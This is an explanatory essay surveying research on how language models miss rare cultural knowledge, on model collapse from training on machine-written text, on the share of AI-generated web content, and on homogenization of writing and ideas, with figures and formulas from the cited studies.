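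One native speaker scored all the explanations, and the models are several generations old, so the exact percentages should be read with caution. Still, multiple-choice questions alone would have hidden nearly all the ignorance that the explanations revealed, which is a warning about how companies test their products. Automated marking would also have hidden much of it. When Uzor and colleagues had Gemini mark the other models' explanations, its scores for language quality were close to the human's, but its scores for factual accuracy were far too high.

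In a larger Indian study, *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had 108 people from 71 regions read 540 stories that six models had set in India. The readers found misrepresentations in 88% of the stories. Some errors were small. In the preparatory interviews, for example, one reader objected to a story in which a family freshly cooks khakhra, a Gujarati snack that people normally buy or keep ready to eat. The researchers then turned the errors into direct questions, and the models answered 76.9% of them correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. The models often had the relevant fact but didn't use it when writing the story.

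Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, compared 54 generated stories with authentic texts from a Rajasthani oral epic, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced stories less similar to the originals than English prompts did. For the Bengali tales, the similarity score was 0.665 with English prompts and 0.393 with Bengali ones. The "originals" were English translations, so if the models replied in the language of the prompt, part of the difference may come from comparing texts in different languages. The Igbo results also include a counterexample, since Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more knowledge when the question was in Igbo.

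### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model can give a wrong answer either because it lacks a fact or because it fails to produce one it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. A model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first show, for example, but fail when asked which band played its first show at that club.

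Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the stored facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying these figures gives overall recall rates of about 84% and 60%. Most of this gap came from facts the model had stored but could not directly recall, since storing rare facts as often as popular ones would have raised the lower rate by only about three points.

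These facts all came from Wikipedia, and even the subject of an unpopular Wikipedia page is well documented compared with an Igbo funeral custom, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on obscure scholarly references. It suggests that the best models now contain most facts that appear a few times in writing, and that the facts truly missing from them are rarer than that.

Knowledge that a model has stored but doesn't use is much easier to recover. When Gemini 3 Pro reasoned step by step before answering, its recall of rare stored facts rose by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for popular ones. Asking for the whole range of answers also helps. Jang and colleagues found that the same GPT-4o that always answered A correctly stated the intended 70/30 split when asked to describe the distribution. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites similar gaps between describing and sampling in frontier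 models. A user who asks which accounts of an event exist, and how common each one is, has a better chance of hearing about the 10% account than a user who asks what happened. But that user has to suspect that a second account exists. Developers could help users who don't suspect this by making models mention serious alternatives by default.

### What size, web search and translation can recover

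Larger models store more rare facts. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of Wikipedia facts a model had failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. For rarer topics, further gains require much larger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout in the reference test. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the dropout score to 0.90 by size alone would take about 50 trillion parameters. They recommend searching for documents instead when a topic is that rare, though they did not test how well this works.

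Web search is the best remedy for anything published online, because the answer no longer depends on what the model has memorized. Search also guards against a typical error that *RPDR* (2026) describes, in which models confuse a rare fact with a more popular one. But the system has to detect that it needs to search, the search engine has to rank the right page highly enough, and the model has to report the page's answer even when another is more familiar. Search can't find an oral tradition that nobody has recorded, and it has few pages to draw on for small languages.

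Translation gives speakers of small languages access to far more than the web pages in their own language contain. For someone who reads only Hausa, a rough translation of a medical page may be much better than nothing. But translation quality is lowest for the languages whose speakers need it most. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the quality of ChatGPT's translations varied widely between African languages and was especially poor for those with little text online. Translation also mostly carries knowledge from large languages into small ones. An Igbo speaker can use it to learn what English-language sources say about medicine or law, but it can't supply the meaning of an Igbo proverb that the model doesn't know in either language.

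## What happens when models are trained on text written by models

People publish what chatbots write for them, and developers collect published text to train new models. Vanmassenhove expects this loop to gradually make the rarer forms of a language less common. Computer scientists call the general effect model collapse. When developers train models on the output of earlier models, variety and accuracy fall, and rare content disappears first.

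### How chance removes rare words

Suppose a very simple model learns only word frequencies from a text of a million words, then writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at random according to those frequencies. The next model learns from the new text. A word that occurred once in the original has a 37% chance of not appearing in the new text. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. A word that happens to appear three times is safer for a while, but it can still be lost in any later generation.

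| Occurrences in the original text | Chance the word is gone after 1 generation | After 5 generations | After 12 generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 23% |
| 100 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | less than one in a million |

A longer text helps, because a word that makes up a fixed share of the language then occurs more often.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a process always ends with a single item left if it runs long enough. The paper uses "early collapse" for the loss of rare items and "late collapse" for the stage when the output barely resembles the original data. Real models add further errors because they may be too simple to represent the data or imperfectly trained.

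In their *Nature* article, the researchers also tested a real language model, OPT-125m, with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages from those articles, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the cycle. The output drifted towards text that the first model rated as highly probable, but later generations also produced strange passages that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original text into each round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the continuations with beam search, a decoding method that looks for likely text, so some of the narrowing probably came from decoding rather than chance.

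### Why keeping the original text helps

In the harsher version of that experiment, each generation of models was trained only on the previous generation's output. The web is different because pages that people wrote ten years ago are still available alongside new ones.

For *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the newest model wrote as many stories as the original collection contained. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on unseen stories rose from round to round. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since models trained on an equally large collection of purely machine-written stories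 still got worse.

They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the error added by round *i* shrinks in proportion to 1/*i*², because each new batch is a smaller part of the growing collection. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times the first round's error.

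This result is less reassuring about rare knowledge than about average quality. The experiment measured average error, which barely changes when a model forgets something that few test stories mention. It also used a very small vocabulary, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. In a similar experiment with photographs of faces, keeping the originals slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, a 2025 paper, cites a finding that a model trained on the accumulated mixture ends up worse than one trained on real data alone.

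### The dispute over what counts as collapse

*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers and finds eight definitions of model collapse. Some researchers require the average error to grow without limit, others count any increase, and others look at whether rare data disappears. One team trained image models whose error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. That team called the result collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

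Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic fall in the average quality of future models, because developers keep old data, collect more of it and filter it better. They also calculate that, in the word-copying example, the expected number of generations before all variety is lost is proportional to the size of the text multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. For the amount of text on the web, that is trillions of generations. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise found that forgetting is slow for simple distributions when the samples are large.

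These timescales are for total collapse, when only one word is left. Nearly everything of value is lost long before then, and a word that occurs once is at risk in the first generation. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the loss of rare items is the danger. They predict that models will lose some rare data, though they can't say how much or how quickly, and they expect disadvantaged groups to bear more of the harm.

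Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper on accumulating data, so he is not neutral in this debate. Elvis Dohmatob and his co-authors are more pessimistic, arguing that synthetic text generally does damage unless its share of the training data shrinks towards zero. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models or datasets made collapse worse. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, finds that even a model trained entirely on machine-written text can avoid collapse if every model it learns from, directly or indirectly, has access to stable data. In 2026 ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues under a blunter title, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World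 Threats*.

### A formula for how much survives

The remedies that work all bring in information from outside the loop, usually text that people have written. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, asks how much of this fresh text a series of models needs and who will supply it. The paper is a preprint and its largest model has only 125 million parameters, but it makes predictions that researchers could check on larger ones. Its central formula is

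q(t+1) = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − u) q(t)

Here q(t) is the share of items, such as words or facts, that generation t still holds. The symbol φ is the chance that the fresh text for the next generation contains a given item. If it doesn't, the item has to come from the previous model's output, and σ is the chance that copying preserves it. A fact can also stop being true between one generation and the next, and u is the chance that it does.

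Whatever the starting value, the share settles at

q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) σ (1 − u))

If φ = 0.40, σ = 0.78 and nothing in the world changes (u = 0), and the first model holds everything, the next three hold 87%, 81% and 78%, and the share levels off at 0.40/0.532, or about 75%. If one fact in ten changes with each generation, the share levels off at about 69%. By a companion formula of Le's, the models would also give outdated versions of roughly another 6%. Without any fresh text, φ is 0 and everything eventually disappears unless copying is perfect and nothing in the world changes.

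The value φ = 0.40 comes from one of Le's experiments, while 0.78 is the value of σ that reproduces the result. Le trained trigram models, which predict each word mainly from the two before it, on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each later generation learned from a text of the same length. A fixed share of that text was fresh sentences from the book, and the previous model wrote the rest. Le then counted the rare words, meaning those outside the thousand most common. A similar experiment used OPT-125m and Wikipedia text.

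| Text used to train each generation | Rare words left, Darwin (12 generations) | Rare words left, Melville (12 generations) | Rare words left, OPT-125m (10 generations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All machine-written | 20% | 18% | 59% |
| 10% fresh | 49% | 47% | 69% |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 73% | 81% |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 87% | 89% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 100% | not tested |

By the twelfth generation, the Darwin model that got no fresh text produced sentences such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." Keeping all the earlier text preserved every rare word, as Gerstgrasser's result would suggest, but the model still got somewhat worse at predicting real text.

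A fixed σ does not fit all of these results. With σ at 0.78 and no fresh text, only 5% of the rare words should remain after twelve generations, but 20% did, because words that occur several times survive copying better than words that occur once. For the trigram models, Le therefore simulated the random copying directly from the word counts. The simulation matched the measured shares to within three percentage points at every generation, so chance alone accounts for almost all the loss in these models.

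Results varied more among neural networks. A small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learned to write Darwin's text letter by letter and misspelled most rare words right away. After six generations, it retained 4% of them without fresh text and 41% with 30% fresh text. OPT-125m kept 59% of rare words without fresh text, much more than the 33% that chance alone would have left. Le restarted each generation from the parameters Meta had published, which already encoded many of these words.

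Le studied facts that change by inventing 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and moving some of them between model generations. When 30% of the text was fresh and nobody moved, OPT-125m named the right city for 19% of the people, compared with 55% when all the text was fresh. When each person had a 40% chance of moving, it gave an outdated city for 8% of them. Models that started from the previous generation's parameters named the right city for 65% of the people when nobody moved, but gave an outdated city for 21% when the chance of moving was 40%. These errors may be worse for users than missing answers, since an outdated answer looks just like a correct one.

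### How filters can speed up the loss

Many quality filters for training text score each passage by how well a small model predicts it and discard surprising passages as noise. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a filter keeps text resembling its own model's training data, and cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

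Le tested the effect of applying a filter of this kind to machine-written text in every generation. In the OPT-125m experiment, keeping the half of the output that the model rated most probable preserved 5% of the rare words, while keeping a random half preserved 57%. For the trigram models, that filter did no worse than random selection. But selecting sentences by their resemblance to human text removed nearly every rare word within twelve generations. A filter that favoured rare words kept more of them, but it also kept the errors around them, and the models' predictions of real text got worse faster than with no filter.

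Other filters use a criterion besides resemblance. Checking an answer against a source, or a program by running it, adds information that the model doesn't already have. Le did not test this approach but cites research in which verification prevented the decline, and an experiment in which selecting text with an AI detector did. The losses in Le's tests are larger than a real developer should expect, because the filters had only synthetic text to choose from, while the web still has plenty of human writing. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) nevertheless cites an argument that collapse may come earlier and be more severe for small languages, because much of their content is rare to begin with.

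### Rogers' paradox and who keeps paying to learn

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers considered a group of people whose environment changes from time to time. Some find out for themselves what works, which takes effort, while others avoid that effort by copying somebody else. When copiers are rare, they do better, because they mostly copy people who have found out for themselves. As copying spreads, more of them copy other copiers, whose information is increasingly out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than people who find out for themselves. At that point people are no better off than if nobody had ever copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

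Le applies the puzzle to people who can either investigate a fact or ask a model. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and investigating takes 0.3 worth of effort, for a net gain of 0.7. People will prefer the model as long as it is right more than 70% of the time. But people who ask the model also write, and their writing repeats its answers, including the errors. The next model learns from that writing, and accuracy falls until it reaches 70%. In general, a model's accuracy ends up at 1 − c, where c is the effort of investigating, in the same units.

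Somebody therefore has to keep learning. If copying is otherwise perfect, the share of training text that must come from people who found things out themselves is

f* = u(1 − c) / (c(1 − u))

With c = 0.3 and one fact in twenty changing per generation, about 12% of the training text has to be fresh. This requires 12% of people to do the learning if models write none of the text directly, and 31% if models write 60% of it, because model text dilutes each learner's writing. If a model always repeats the majority view in its training text, the share of fresh text has to be higher, about 32% in Le's simulation, since an old answer can stay in the majority after it has become false.

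When learning takes everyone the same effort, it doesn't matter who does it. In reality, a doctor can check a medical claim more easily than a patient can. Le finds that the people who learn most easily go on learning and gain nothing from the model, while those who find learning hardest gain the most. When the effort required is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and models write 30% of the text, the average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without a model. The strict paradox then no longer holds, though the people who supply the knowledge still aren't rewarded for it.

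Checking answers is another solution. If checking an answer reduces a user's payoff by only 0.05, and the user investigates only when the answer is wrong, the average payoff settles at about 0.93. This holds even when learning reduces everyone's payoff by the same amount. That is a good reason to show sources that users can check quickly. Nobody has yet tested the theory with real users, and it assumes that people contribute less original knowledge once they can ask a model.

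### How much of the web is machine-written

In a 2022 report, Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026 (cited in Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025). The latest measurements are far lower. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. That share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

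Machine-written text is most common on little-known sites. It appears on 27.5% of pages in the tier of sites with the fewest important links, compared with 11.6% in the most central tier. The share is about 6% on American university and government domains and 29.5% on .com sites. It is 32.8% for pages only in English, nearly twice the 17.0% for pages with no English. A developer who draws more heavily on well-connected sites would avoid some of this text, but would also leave out small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, which probably contain some rare knowledge.

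In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) put the figure much lower, with only 10% of the English pages they sampled in July 2026 showing significant signs of AI authorship. Both teams used the same detector, but Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors, combined it with a second detector for English pages, and left out pages with very little text. These differences don't obviously explain why their estimate for English pages is more than three times as high, so the share of pages written with AI is much less certain than its upward trend.

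Newer pages contain more machine-written text. The Pew figure rises to over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 35% of newly published websites were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. In a count reported by Axios, the marketing firm Graphite found that since late 2024, roughly half of new articles had been written by AI.

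### What developers do about it

Developers don't disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to know exactly how they handle this text. One approach is to remove it. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes scoring a collection for machine-written text before training, on the grounds that developers must presume that any large crawl is contaminated. Existing filters catch some of the worst material. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. Two Common Crawl snapshots contained 36 of these pages, and one of the pages ended up in FineWeb, a widely available training collection. The language filter had classified that page as English with 98.5% confidence. Deliberately faulty computer code got through far more often, with 93.6% of it passing another collection's filters.

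Other developers produce synthetic text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies ways to have models rephrase web pages, for example as tutorials. This is safer than having a model write from memory because each new document has a source that may be human-written. Rephrasing can still flatten the style or drop an unusual detail.

The simplest protection is to keep text from before ChatGPT. Schaeffer and colleagues believe that the leading companies already have large stores of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) used a collection from before 2023 that probably contains little AI-generated text, and found that filtering mattered less as computing power increased. If that holds for the largest models, developers could keep more of the odd pages that filters now discard. But text from 2022 can't supply facts that have changed since, so developers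 also need recent pages, where machine-written text is most common.

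## Whether models make writing, ideas and opinions more alike

Language models may reduce variety in what people write, think and make, as well as in later models. If millions of writers get help from the same few models, their essays, plans and opinions may grow more alike, even while each one improves. Researchers call this homogenization.

Studies of homogenization measure four things, and authors often cite evidence for one as if it proved another. For example, evidence that a model gives everyone the same suggestion doesn't show that anyone follows it.

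| Where the sameness might be | What researchers need to compare it with | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model's answers to the same request | Different people's answers to that request | Strong |
| Answers from different models | Different people's answers to that request | Fairly strong on creativity tests, but researchers dispute the size of the effect |
| Work by people who use a model | Work by similar people without one | Good, though from a few short experiments |
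| Writing in a whole culture | Writing from before language models, adjusted for changes in length, topic and who takes part | Moderate for style, weak for ideas and opinions |

### How researchers measure similarity

Most of these studies use embeddings. An embedding program turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a collection of n texts, researchers usually report the average over all pairs:

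H = Σ_{i≠j} cos(x_i, x_j) / (n(n − 1))

A higher H means less variety, but factors other than meaning also affect the score. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) measured the similarity of 20,000 long Reddit comments using only their first 10 words, then their first 150. In an embedding program called DeBERTa, the average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968. The choice of program matters even more. Random pairs of comments score 0.92 in DeBERTa and 0.11 in another program, mpnet. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what ordinary human texts score in the same program.

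### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known study of how similar models' answers are, *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that users had typed to a chatbot and chose 100 for testing. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

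Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues fear that repeated exposure to such answers will make human thought more uniform.

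Rylan Schaeffer, who had already criticized loose definitions of model collapse, re-examined this evidence with four colleagues in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026). They object mainly to the use of random pairs of responses as a baseline. A blurb for an invented religion and an answer about oxygen in the atmosphere share no topic or format, so they are bound to score low on similarity. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the random pairs only a reference for the scale.

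Schaeffer and colleagues ran a harder test on answers from 43 of the original models, pairing those that responded to the same request with different ideas. One answer might compare time to a river, and the other might compare it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them passed the 0.8 mark, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program had sorted the answers by idea. In the original study, at least 61% of same-request pairs passed it. Ordinary pairs pass the mark two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so a real effect remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

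Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new answers from 15 more recent models asked for a metaphor for time. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6% (some answers offered several metaphors). In the original answers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. They therefore reject the description of two clusters, since both sets have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. But the newer models repeated themselves about as much as the old ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model.

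Nobody knows how often people would choose the river. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, so the 80.5% figure could reflect a sharp loss of variety or just match how often people make it. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers to their requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

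Other studies include human baselines. For *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. Different models' answers were much more alike than different people's, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with people who answered the same prompts, across 13 languages. In plots for English, Japanese, Basque and Chinese, the models' answers cluster together, while people's answers spread thinly over the same area. The size of the gap depended far more on how well a model handled a language than on features of the language such as its word structure.

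The most useful comparison for judging ideas is in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), which compared 200 product ideas from people with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that college students could buy for less than $50. The average similarity was 0.22 among the human ideas and 0.41 to 0.43 among GPT-4's. After a language model rephrased all 400 ideas, removing most differences of style, 80% to 90% of the gap remained, so GPT-4's ideas were more alike in content as well as in wording.

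GPT-4's ideas were also better on average, judged by whether customers said they would buy the product, and were seven times as likely as human ideas to rank in the top tenth. Fewer customers tended to say they would buy the human ideas that were very different from all of GPT-4's, so some of the missing variety consisted of bad ideas. The lack of variety could still hurt a company looking for one excellent product, because the best idea may be an unusual one.

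### Ways to get more varied answers

Rewording a request is the easiest remedy. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of the answers' embeddings more than tripled. Among the answers that a language model could classify by idea, the two strongest rewordings also cut the share with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. But the share of all answers that it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase. Some of the extra spread may therefore come from odd wording rather than new ideas, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were any good.

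Changing the model or mixing several models can do more. Terwiesch and colleagues scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity:

| Source of the product ideas | Diversity |
| --- | --- |
| People | 0.773 |
| Four vendors' models, mixed equally | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o | 0.679 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 0.585 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |

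Newer models were often more varied than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, kept proposing desk organizers. Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero lowered its score from 0.679 to 0.618.

The mixed pool was about as varied as people's ideas, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the hivemind claim. It held 25 ideas from each of four models, so about three-quarters of all pairs combined ideas from different models. Since the pool scored 0.763, those pairs must have averaged about 0.77, which makes them as different as two people's ideas. Jiang and colleagues had warned that mixing models might not bring real variety. Whether it does seems to depend on the task, and an average can also hide the same idea recurring.

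Another common trick is to give the model a different persona for each answer. Terwiesch and colleagues report that personas made their product ideas more varied, as did random design constraints and instructions to reason in steps. But their reanalysis of a 2024 study by Boussioux and others found the opposite. When GPT-4 described unmet needs in recycling and reuse, its answers had an average similarity of 0.465 without a persona and 0.56 with random ones, compared with 0.254 for people. In the product study, having people name the needs and the model propose solutions worked particularly well. As the number of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, they covered almost as wide a range as the human ideas, though they rarely fell in some areas that people had explored.

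Jiang and colleagues want developers to deal with the problem in training, so that users don't have to. One of their results suggests starting with the programs developers use to score answers during training. They had 25 people rate each of many answers, and found that the programs agreed less well with people when several answers were about equally good. A program that prefers one of two equally good answers will teach a model to give that one, which adds to the effect of human raters' preference for typical answers. But they didn't test a training method to fix this, and Schaeffer and colleagues call it premature to demand expensive retraining when simple prompts already change the measurements.

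### Experiments with people who use models

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published the experiment that most later work cites. They collected 293 short stories, some by writers who had seen story ideas from GPT-4. Those ideas improved the individual stories but made them more alike. Seeing one AI idea increased a story's similarity to the others in its group by 0.56 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average story in that group was more like the rest of its group than about 71% of the unaided stories were like theirs.

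Liu and Shu ran the same stories through three embedding programs and found the effect in all of them, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations. The assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer, which explained part of the effect in DeBERTa but probably not all of it. The result reversed under a common correction that subtracts the average embedding of all the stories from each story's embedding, then scales what remains to a standard length. The assisted stories were close to the average, so little remained after the subtraction, and the scaling magnified small differences until these stories looked more varied than the others. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same stories by choosing different corrections.

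Later experiments mostly agree with Doshi and Hauser. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined the results of 28 studies. People with AI help produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. It is fairly secure that diversity fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The estimate comes from only six experiments in four studies, one of them Doshi and Hauser's. Its margin of error runs from 0.40 to 1.33, and it falls to 0.66 without one outlying experiment.

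Convergence can also favour one culture over another. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people from India and the United States write about cultural topics, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles and also changed what they wrote about. Americans gained more in efficiency from the suggestions than Indians did.

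All these experiments are artificial. Participants usually have one short task, little reason to stand out and a model they didn't choose. Outside the laboratory, people can choose their model, reword their requests and throw away suggestions they find dull.

### What has changed in public writing

Computer code gives the clearest view of ordinary use because researchers can separate its wording from its method. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs published between 2019 and mid-2026 for machine-learning contests on the site Kaggle. Many of these programs need a seed, an arbitrary number that makes their random steps repeatable. Programmers have long liked 42 because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. The share of programs with a seed using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% in May 2026.

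Burtch then compared the programs within each contest using two measures. One counted short sequences of code, and the other used an embedding meant to capture a program's approach. He checked the measures on artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles, and found that the first tracked naming style and the second tracked method. After ChatGPT's release, the contest programs grew more alike in wording but not in approach. Variable names and the commands for loading and plotting data converged, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not.

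He thinks people keep the choices they care about and delegate the rest. For example, a contestant tells the assistant which algorithm to use but doesn't mention the random seed. If he is right, ideas will converge wherever people let the model choose them. His own data contain a hint of this, since contests with more AI-written comments had slightly more similar approaches on one of his two measures. The effect may also be stronger outside Kaggle, because Kaggle contestants don't win by doing the same as everyone else.

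Prose style has converged too. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, a 2026 study of writing at a computing conference, Sourati and others analyzed 880,000 texts and found that writing had become more uniform and less complex while its core content stayed the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that research abstracts written since language models appeared carry weaker traces of the author's native language than earlier ones. When the researchers had a model rewrite all the abstracts, the traces weakened by more than that. They treat this larger drop as an upper limit, since many authors use no model or use one only for parts of a text. Some authors may be glad to lose these traces if reviewers had held their English against them.

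Evidence about opinions is much weaker, and comment length explains most of the effect behind the most direct claim. Fengming Liu had reported that conservatives on Reddit, but not liberals, became more alike after ChatGPT's release. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. DeBERTa gives shorter texts lower similarity scores, so the scores fell while the comments shrank and levelled off when the shrinking stopped. Under Liu's original method, this change in trend looked like a move towards sameness. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group or month, 81% of the supposed effect remained.

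In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), Liu withdrew the claim but added that AI may still affect discussion elsewhere or on a smaller scale. Liu and Shu found the same error in the opposite direction on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Answers on two of its technical sites grew longer after ChatGPT's release and seemed to become more alike, but that effect disappeared when Liu and Shu accounted for length.

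News can cause a similar mistake. Reddit comments became more alike in the week of a major political event and the week after, and the effect was gone by the sixth week. The largest jump on the liberal forum came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. Researchers who only compared the years before and after ChatGPT would wrongly attribute such jumps to AI.

### Whether personalized models could fragment culture instead

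Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors left open whether models would make culture more uniform or more fragmented. Models could fragment it if assistants that remember users' tastes and politics give each user a different answer. People would then share fewer facts, stories and references. So far this is mostly a prediction, and the mixed results with personas suggest that telling a model whom it is writing for doesn't reliably change the content.

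People could grow more like their own group and less like everyone else at the same time. Suppose two equally large groups start with an average similarity of 0.30, both within each group and between them. Then similarity within each group rises to 0.35, while similarity between them falls to 0.25. About half of all pairs are within a group and half are across groups, so the overall average is still 0.30. A study that reported only this average would show no change.

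Liu and Shu used a distance measure that can detect such a split. They added the average similarities within the left and right camps and subtracted twice the similarity between the camps. In the example, this distance goes from 0 to 0.20. On the forum r/AskConservatives, it fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022 and then stayed flat until the data ended in December 2025. On r/AskALiberal, it fell from 0.0080 to 0.0025, then drifted up slightly. The camps became more alike before ChatGPT existed, and neither forum shows much fragmentation since. But the data don't record who used an AI assistant, let alone a personalized one, so this is a weak test of the prediction.

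### When models share mistakes

Relying on the same model can make writing dull, but more seriously, it can shut people out of jobs or loans. Burtch uses the term algorithmic monoculture for when many decision-makers, such as employers or lenders, rely on the same algorithm and so make the same errors. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same screening tool, and it wrongly rejects only 10%, one qualified applicant in ten can't get a job from any of them. Those applicants are far worse off, even though the tool wrongly rejects half as many people as each employer did.

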